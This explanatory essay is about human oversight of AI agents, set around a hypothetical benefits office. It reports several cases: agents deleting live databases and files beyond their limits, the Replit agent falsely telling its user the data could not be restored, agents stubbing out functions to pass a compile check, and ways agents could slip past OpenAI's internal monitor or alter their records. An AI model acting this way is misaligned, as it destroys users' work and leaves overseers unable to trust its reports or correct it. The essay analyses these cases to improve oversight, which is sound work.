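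Buying the second monitor from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the office would learn much more by testing particular pairs on its own claims than by checking whether the suppliers differ.

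Adding many more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. If nine checkers were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

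The office may do better by giving the second checker different evidence. Two monitors that read the same payslip will both find £1,900, even if different developers built them. If one of them instead estimates the claimant's income from bank statements alone, without access to the agents' finding, it could arrive at a different figure.

The office can also detect some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers, using a method from Gorbett and colleagues that asks each checker about a statement and its opposite. For example, it could ask each monitor whether a claimant's income is over the limit and, separately, whether it is at or below the limit. A monitor that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both monitors do this on the same claim, they share an error. But in the researchers' worked example, this exposes only six of ten shared errors. In the other four,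 both checkers consistently give the wrong answer, so the test can't distinguish them from two checkers that are right. Checkers trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the test is weakest for the checkers an office would most like to buy.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor its internal agents and alert people to signs of misalignment, meaning that an agent is acting against its makers' intentions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of this system. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and to the monitor's prompts. They also interviewed about a dozen staff.

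*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates that the monitor was set up to cover between 75% and 94% of the work of agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2% of the work of OpenAI's internal Codex agents.

The monitor skipped events in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. The monitor therefore covered roughly 89% of Codex traffic, so even if it caught 90% of the problems in the traffic it checked, it would have caught only 80% of them overall. It also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so a long run could go unchecked until it ended.

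OpenAI's staff had found the memory problem before the outside evaluators arrived, and fixed it during the review. The evaluators also found ways for an agent to get around the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the patches.

Monitoring can be quick when it works. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's report on an agent that contacted an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. If the benefits office took that long to halt a faulty workflow, its agents would decide more than 170 more claims. A fast monitor is much less useful if the person who receives the flag can't stop the agents or needs hours to decide whether to stop them.

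METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report*, in which the company argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

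That agreement is fairly uncomfortable, since the models' limits may not last. It also shows why outsiders need to see more than a company publishes. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they kept their conclusions. The outsiders at OpenAI, who could read the code, estimated how much traffic the monitor missed. A reviewer who has only the company's description of its monitor can find weak arguments in that description, but is much less likely to find a gap that the company doesn't know about.

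### Reading a model's internal activity

Many monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and this evidence may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about models doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

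An alternative is to monitor the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it works. Lindsey's team has made progress on tools that translate them into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production. But according to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

A checker that reads activations is not necessarily independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. This result isn't strong evidence against Lindsey's tools, because they are meant to catch a model that is thinking something it doesn't write.

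A benefits office probably couldn't run such a monitor itself, because ordinary customers who use a model over the internet receive its text but not its activations. The office would have to rely on the supplier or run an openly available model on its own computers.

### Who checks the monitor

If the office can't trust its agents without a monitor, it seems to have little reason to trust the monitor, which is another AI system that makes mistakes. Adding monitors to check monitors either goes on forever or ends with an AI system that nobody checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well have found real weaknesses in the assessment, but a reader who doubts Claude has little reason to be reassured.

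The office can check the monitor without redoing its work or adding a second monitor. It can give the monitor claims whose faults are already known, much as a shopkeeper tests her scales with a one-kilogram weight. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%, whether it reads 500 claims a day or 50,000. Because the number of tests doesn't have to grow with the number of claims, people can keep up with the tests even though they could never keep up with the agents. The chain of checks can therefore end with a person.

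The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the planted errors have to resemble real ones, just as they must when the office tests a human reviewer. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the *Risk Report* lists this among the limitations of Anthropic's evaluations. The office can partly address these problems by having caseworkers read a random sample of the claims the monitor passed, which will contain real errors of kinds nobody thought to plant.

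The test also assumes that the monitor receives an accurate trace. Even a monitor that performs perfectly on complete records will miss whatever the records leave out, as happened with the skipped Codex traffic. Rein argues that the systems that record and display agents' work need the same protection as other security-critical infrastructure, because an agent that could alter its record could hide what it had done. He notes that AI systems have so far been fairly bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs.

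The reply also depends on people who know the right answers. Someone has to recognise that a one-off payment was back pay before she can plant the error or tell whether a flag is correct. If the office's last experienced caseworkers leave and nobody learns to decide a claim without the agents, the chain will end with an AI system that nobody can check.

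## Limits set in advance and the power to stop

A caseworker who can recognise back pay can also use that knowledge before the agents start work, when she and the director decide which files the agents may open, how many payments they may stop in a day, and which actions they may never take. Ordinary software then enforces these limits on every claim, including the ones nobody reads.

| Limit | Example in the benefits office | What can still go wrong |
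|---|---|---|
| Permission | The search agent can read bank statements but can't change or delete them | It misreads a statement |
| Cap | The agents may refuse or stop at most 90 claims a day | All 90 are wrong |
| Closed test environment | A new agent works on copies of old claims, and its letters go nowhere | Real claims contain something the old ones didn't |
| Plan approval | The director approves a plan for rechecking 3,000 claims | The agents depart from the plan |
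| Staged release | A new version decides 25 claims a day before it decides all 500 | Up to 25 people a day get a bad decision |
| Reversible actions | The agents suspend a payment for five days before ending it | A family needs the money on the second day |

Staged release takes little staff time for what the office learns from it. At 25 claims a day, the new version decides 300 claims in 12 working days, and one caseworker can check nearly all of them at 20 minutes each. If checks of 300 claims found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%.

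Luo and Leon-Garcia call the full set of permitted actions a "behavioral envelope". Their design has software that enforces permissions and another program that controls changes to the workflow itself, such as adding an agent. Without the second program, an agent that can't delete files might start a helper that can.

### Whether setting a limit is oversight

A limit set in advance works without anyone watching, while oversight requires someone to notice a problem and respond. If software is capped at 90 refusals, it holds back the 91st even when no caseworker is monitoring it, but the cap does not detect errors in the first 90.

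The director who chose the cap meets most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. She has causal power over every claim, and her intentions may be good. Her self-control is probably better than a reviewer's, because she can choose the number at a quiet time instead of between approval requests. But her epistemic access is poor, because she may not know about a problem on the day it happens.

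Setting a limit and never checking on it is a human decision about the workflow, but it isn't oversight. It becomes part of oversight if the director regularly finds out how often the agents reach the limit and what happens to the claims below it, and then changes the limit when it works badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might count the limit alone as oversight, because responsibility for a bad limit traces back to her either way. The distinction is still useful in practice, because without it an office could describe its agents as under human oversight just because someone set a limit two years ago.

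### Share trading without a person on each order

Stock markets faced this problem long before AI agents. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that checking afterwards was not enough because automated systems could place over 1,000 orders a second. A system that malfunctioned unnoticed for two minutes could send 120,000 orders, worth $720 million at 300 shares an order and $20 a share. Some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no automatic check, a practice known as "naked" access.

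The Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is out of range and orders that look like duplicates, but nobody has to approve an ordinary trade.

Under the rule, the broker must still keep direct control of the financial limits, review the whole system at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that it complies. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, SEC staff left the size of the thresholds to each broker's "reasonable business judgment". The benefits office needs a similar arrangement, in which software applies the limit and people remain answerable for whether it is sensible.

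The judgement behind a limit can be bad. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems with firms' controls. It also wants firms to make sure they reverse temporary changes to thresholds. A benefits office that raises its cap for a busy December could easily still have the higher one in June.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

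Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to the rule when its systems failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying that account.

Knight used a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the feature. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

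When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes from 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 trades per order.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

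The staff then had to work out what was wrong while the orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, five minutes of deliberation cost about $50 million, though the actual loss in any five minutes would have depended on share prices. Even this rough figure shows why the decision to disconnect had to be made before the emergency.

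Knight could easily have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. On the morning of the failure, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

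### How long there is to stop

Stopping a workflow prevents serious harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until serious harm

Agents that can delete data can leave very little time to stop them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an agent that wiped the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups kept on the same storage, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

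| Case | Time until serious harm | Could a person have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | 9 seconds | Almost certainly not |
| The 48,000 files | Under two minutes | Only someone already watching |
| Knight Capital | About $10 million a minute | Yes, at a high price |
| Rent payment stopped on Monday, due on Friday | Four days | Yes, if someone spots the mistake |

OpenAI took nearly three hours to halt the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. Among the cases in the table, that would be fast enough only for Friday's rent, and far too slow for the rest.

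An office will often gain more by slowing the harm than by training people to respond faster. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, already kept data for 48 hours after a customer deleted it from the website's dashboard. But Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and sent the command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted data at once. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told another customer, who had lost data on 13 April 2026, that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made from the dashboard.

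Railway recovered PocketOS's data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface could now be undone for 48 hours too. The owner now has two days to respond to the same command instead of nine seconds. Somebody still has to notice the deletion in that time, so one made on Friday evening becomes permanent before anyone returns on Monday.

### The Replit database

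In the best-known case of this kind, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, gave an agent an instruction that he thought was a limit. He was using the agent, made by the company Replit, to build an app in July 2025. On the ninth day it deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his warnings only added text to the model's input. The agent also had access to the live data because the app used a single database for testing and real business. Lemkin had no time to intervene. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's statement that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", barely long enough for a person to read a command.

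The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. The feature would have been no use to Lemkin if he had believed the agent. An office should keep its recovery instructions somewhere staff can find them without asking the agents.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback feature and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* now says that the agent's sessions connect to the test database. Separating the databases protects live data much better than another warning would, because it works even if the agent ignores everything the user writes. However, SaaStr doubted that the planning mode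 would enforce a freeze, since a freeze also has to hold when the agent is not in that mode.

### Where limits and stop switches fail

Nobody can list everything an agent might do. Railway had protected one route to accidental deletion, but the agent took another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that automatic stop switches have a similar problem, because someone has to specify in advance which events will trigger the switch, and this will often be impossible for an agent working in unfamiliar situations.

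The office can avoid part of this problem by listing what the agents may do and blocking everything else. It can also set limits on totals, which work whatever the cause of the fault. If Knight's $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it would have stopped the fault even though nobody had foreseen that Power Peg would run again. Similarly, a cap on refusals works whether the agents have misread payslips or applied last year's rules. But a cap doesn't prevent harm that takes only a few actions, such as a single letter that reveals a claimant's refuge to a violent partner.

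Approving a plan has a different weakness, which is that an agent may not follow it. The office can set permissions to match the plan, so that agents rechecking 3,000 claims can read files but can't send letters. Permissions work less well when the plan involves changing something. Agents correcting income figures need permission to edit them, and they can use it to enter wrong ones.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a claimant's rent to a new bank account. It cancels the old payment, someone presses the stop button, and the new payment never begins. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk system "in a safe state". But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent which has taken irreversible actions may have no such state to return to.

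Rollback has the same difficulty. If the office discovers a fault on Wednesday evening and restores Monday evening's database, it loses two days of decisions on about 1,000 claims, most of them correct. It also can't recall the letters it has already sent. Sometimes there may be nothing to restore. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

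Some of this is ordinary engineering. The agent can set up the new payment before it cancels the old one. The office can hold letters for a day before posting them, and keep backups where no agent has permission to delete them. These measures wouldn't make every action reversible, so Gardhouse and colleagues are right that an office shouldn't rely on a stop switch. The office should still have the switch, but it should also keep agents away from actions it can't undo.

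### What tight limits cost

Tighter limits reduce what the agents can do. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work by themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia want limits that don't reduce an agent to a fixed sequence of steps.

The drawback is easiest to see with a cap. The office normally refuses or stops 60 of its 500 claims a day. If that number varies only by chance, it will exceed 70 about one day in 13 and almost never exceed 90. Now suppose a fault adds 20 wrong refusals a day.

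| Cap | How often a normal day exceeds it | How often a day with the fault exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 day in 13 | Nearly 9 days in 10 |
| 90 | Almost never | About 1 day in 10 |

With a cap of 70, the office will probably learn of the fault on the first day, but about once in 13 normal days it will also make claimants wait needlessly. With a cap of 90, it avoids those delays but may miss the fault for two weeks. The higher cap would still limit a failure like Knight's. If the agents suddenly refused everyone, it would hold back 410 of the 500 refusals.

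The office could set two limits instead of one, so that the software alerts a caseworker at 70 and blocks further refusals at 90. Looking at some files after an alert would take her an hour or so every few weeks, and the block would work even if she never read the alert.

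## Checking the result instead of the steps

A cap on refusals limits how many wrong decisions take effect, but doesn't show which decisions are right. For some kinds of work, people can find that out by testing the result, without reading any of the steps.

Suppose the benefits office has agents rewrite the old program that calculates how much rent to pay. The caseworkers can't read code, but they can run both programs on 100,000 past claims and compare the amounts. If the programs disagree on 40 claims, one caseworker can examine them all in about 13 hours, at 20 minutes each.

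People still have to decide what counts as correct, by writing or approving a *specification* that states what a result must satisfy. Here, the specification is that the new program must pay what the old one paid. If the old program wrongly counted back pay as income, the new one will pass only if it makes the same mistake.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language so that it behaves as before. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that Bun kept suffering from memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler refuses to accept. (A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run.)

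Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 1,339 hours to read them, or nearly eight months of full-time work. The port took 11 days, or 264 hours. About 64 Claude agents worked at a time, and at their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than three hours to read at the same rate.

Sumner relied mainly on tests that Bun already had. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions, each of which compares something the program did with what it should have done. The tests were written in a different language from either version of Bun, so they worked on both. Sumner merged the new code only after it passed every test on six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

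Sumner also had at least two other Claude agents look for bugs in each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. He checked that these reviewers were catching differences between the old and new code, and read a lot of the code himself with the two versions side by side. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

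An early instruction from Sumner shows how a check can go wrong. He told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. This met his specification, so he had to write a better one.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke, and his team had fixed them all. In one case, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust dropped it from the version users receive. A person reading line by line could easily have missed that too. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more, but presumably none of the tests did.

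Jarmak separates whether an automatic check ran properly on the right piece of work from whether it can distinguish good work from bad. Sumner established the first by making sure that the agents hadn't skipped any tests. But the tests missed the 19 regressions, so developers shouldn't treat passing tests as proof that code is correct.

Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is a very good result, though the count includes only faults that somebody noticed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But the new version has had plenty of real use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison, a software developer, found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

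### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, ported the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in 2026. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub worked in steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

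| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| How the new code went in | All at once | In 128 separate changes |
| Main checks | Existing tests, AI reviewers, some reading by Sumner | Automated tests, human review |
| Hours to read it all at 400 lines an hour | 1,339 | 2,000 |

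People at GitHub reviewed the changes, but reading all of the code at that speed would have taken three or four people the whole 14.5 weeks. If the 128 changes contained all the new code, each averaged about 6,250 lines, or nearly 16 hours of reading. The reviewers probably also relied heavily on the tests.

Replacing software one part at a time makes faults easier to trace, since a new problem most likely comes from the latest change. Sumner rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. His choice seems reasonable for a program with such thorough tests, but a benefits office with weaker tests would be safer replacing its software in steps.

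In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) questions headlines that credited GitHub's port to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Such figures can also mislead by leaving out the work of writing tests. Sumner puts the AI cost of Bun's port at about $165,000, which doesn't include the work of writing 60,000 tests. Without them, he would have had little reason to trust the result.

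### Proofs that nobody reads

Tests cover only the inputs that a person or program tries. After the port, Sumner's team ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. But there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, so 100 billion attempts would cover at most one in twelve trillion of them.

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input. In *formal verification*, someone states a property of the program in precise logical terms and proves that the program has it. A *proof checker*, a fairly small program, then checks that each step of the proof follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI particularly well, because if a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model must try again, so people don't have to review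 the proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote a computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and would take about 16 years of full-time work to read at 400 lines an hour, but the theorem is stated in one line. A careful mathematician would read that line and the definitions it depends on, and rely on the proof checker for the rest.

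In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, did something similar for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

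The proofs cover 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

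Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, which would take one person about 225 years. But anyone who relies on the proofs has to understand what the test programs do, because the proofs guarantee nothing about functions those programs never call. Relying on the proofs also means trusting the checker and the project's models of the processor and of Linux. If the model of the processor is wrong, the proofs may not hold for the real one.

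Even then, the proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A proof about the RISC-V version doesn't automatically apply to the x86 version, because the compiler produces different instructions. Others have begun to verify x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof for an x86 program running on Linux.

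A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a benefits calculator that wrongly counted back pay as income would never crash, but it would deny benefits to the same people every time.

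### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the benefits office wants a proof that its new program applies the £1,800 income limit correctly, even to a claimant whose £1,900 payslip includes £250 of back pay. The office could write the specification in several ways:

| Specification | A program that provably meets it | What happens to her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuse anyone whose income is within the limit | Approves every claim | She is paid, and so is everyone over the limit |
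| Refuse exactly those whose latest payslip is over £1,800 | Compares the payslip with £1,800 | The office wrongly refuses her |
| Refuse exactly those whose latest payslip, minus back pay, is over £1,800 | Subtracts back pay, then compares | She is paid, if someone has recorded the back pay |

All three proofs are valid, so a proof checker would accept them. The first specification is too weak because a useless program can satisfy it. The second is precise, but it states the wrong rule. The third is right, but it helps only if the agent that reads the payslips labels the £250 correctly, and the proof doesn't cover that agent.

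*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about real software. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe some code in formal terms and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't show that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe this work still needs experts, but the back-pay example suggests they are right.

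Some requirements may not fit into a formal specification at all. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a language for describing how systems should behave, can't express some properties. A rule that no more than one traffic light is ever green is easy to write in TLA+, but a requirement that a refusal letter be clear to a frightened claimant would be much harder.

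### Checking a specification

A specification is usually far shorter than the work it governs, so people have time to read it slowly. The readers should include someone who knows the subject, because a programmer would probably see nothing wrong with "latest payslip". Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people have gaps in their understanding of programs written by AI agents. A specification can fill some of those gaps, but only if people understand it.

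The office can also test the specification. A caseworker could take 50 past claims that she is sure how to decide, including some with back pay, and check whether the specification matches her answers. She could then have an agent write deliberately bad programs, such as one that approves everybody and one that uses last year's limit. If the specification accepts any of them, it is too weak.

The agents should not write the specification by describing what their own program does. The specification would then include any errors in the program, so checking the program against it would not reveal them. If an agent does draft the specification, a caseworker should compare the draft with the benefit rules before anyone looks at the code.

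### Measuring what happens

Sometimes the best check is to see what happens when people use the result. Sumner ran the same job 2,000 times on both versions of Bun. By the end, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Anyone can see from this, without reading the code, that the port fixed a memory leak. The benefits office could likewise check an agent's forecast of next month's claims by counting the claims once the month is over.

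Here the specification is the choice of what to measure. If the office judges its agents by the number of complaints, that number will fall when the agents treat people better, but also when they stop explaining in their letters how to complain. The office should choose the measure before it sees the results, and consider what else could change the number.

Reviewers can also measure an outcome only after the work has taken effect. The delay matters little for a forecast that nobody has acted on yet, but a lot when the work affects a family's rent.

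### Where there is no test

Suppose the director asks the agents whether the office should close its telephone line, now that most people apply online. They write a ten-page brief recommending closure. The director can check the number of calls and the cost of answering them, and an AI system could check every sum. But she has no old program to compare the recommendation with. The recommendation depends on how much weight to give people who can't use a website, and sensible directors with the same facts might disagree about that. The agents may also have left evidence out of the brief, as the agent did in its answer about the online form.

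Most assessments and policy advice are like this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This may be partly because companies can train models on millions of problems that a computer can mark, while nobody has an answer key for closing a telephone line. If the paper is right, AI is less reliable on the same work that people are least able to check.

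The gap also makes it risky to carry trust from one kind of work to the other. An office that has seen its agents port a program without a serious fault may assume the agents' policy briefs are just as good. The same can happen within a single brief. If it contains 40 statements and the 30 that anyone can check are all correct, the director may trust the other ten much more, including the recommendation.

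Later outcomes can serve as a substitute, but they take a long time to collect. Suppose one AI system gives good advice 70% of the time and another 60%, and the office can eventually tell which advice was good. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the office would need about 180 pieces of advice from each system. If each system advised on 12 major decisions a year, that would take 15 years, and the suppliers would have replaced both systems long before then.

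Judging a single outcome is also hard. If more people fall behind with their rent after the telephone line closes, the cause might be the closure or a rise in local rents. If the director rejects the advice and keeps the line open, she never finds out what closing it would have done.

The office could learn faster by asking each system for ten dated predictions in every brief, such as how many callers will switch to the website within three months. It would then have 120 predictions a year from each system and could reach 180 in 18 months. Predictions in the same brief may all fail for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent ones would. They also test only the system's ability to forecast, which is just part of giving good advice.

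For some decisions a trial would be better still. The office could close the line in half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest after six months. Suppose the office finds that closing the line everywhere would save £200,000 a year and leave 30 more people behind with their rent. The director would know far more than she could learn from the brief, but she would still have to decide whether the saving was worth it, which she could not settle by measuring more.

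## What the law requires and the right to contest

The director can weigh savings against rent arrears herself, but the law limits how far she can leave decisions about individual claimants to her agents. None of the rules below requires a person to check every interaction. Some require a person to be involved in certain decisions, and others mainly require the office to make a person available when a claimant objects.

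The benefits office pays in pounds, so it has to follow UK law. A similar office in Dublin would have to follow the European Union's rules, which are more detailed.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, these include some systems that control access to essential public services. Agents that decide housing benefit claims would almost certainly count.

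Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the office couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having a caseworker sign each letter. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the classification depends on what a system is for, so adding a person makes no difference. The office also couldn't avoid it by describing its three agents as separate products, because AI systems that form part of a larger one would generally count as a single system.

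Article 14 of the Act requires the *provider*, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it in any particular situation, and stop the system. A caseworker must be able to reverse any of the day's 500 decisions, but Article 14 doesn't require her to look at all of them.

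The lawmakers demanded more for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences, and allows the system's operator to be one of the two. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those areas probably use such systems most.

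Neither sampling nor an AI monitor can satisfy a rule that requires two people to check each identification. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This seems to allow sampling, escalation, and monitors that alert a caseworker. A monitor that alerts nobody wouldn't be enough, because the overseers must be people.

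It is still unsettled how much sampling or escalation would be enough. The Commission's draft guidelines aren't binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Separate guidelines on the oversight requirements are to follow.

### What the office itself would have to do

The benefits office would be a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to tell claimants that it uses AI in decisions about them. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the authorities.

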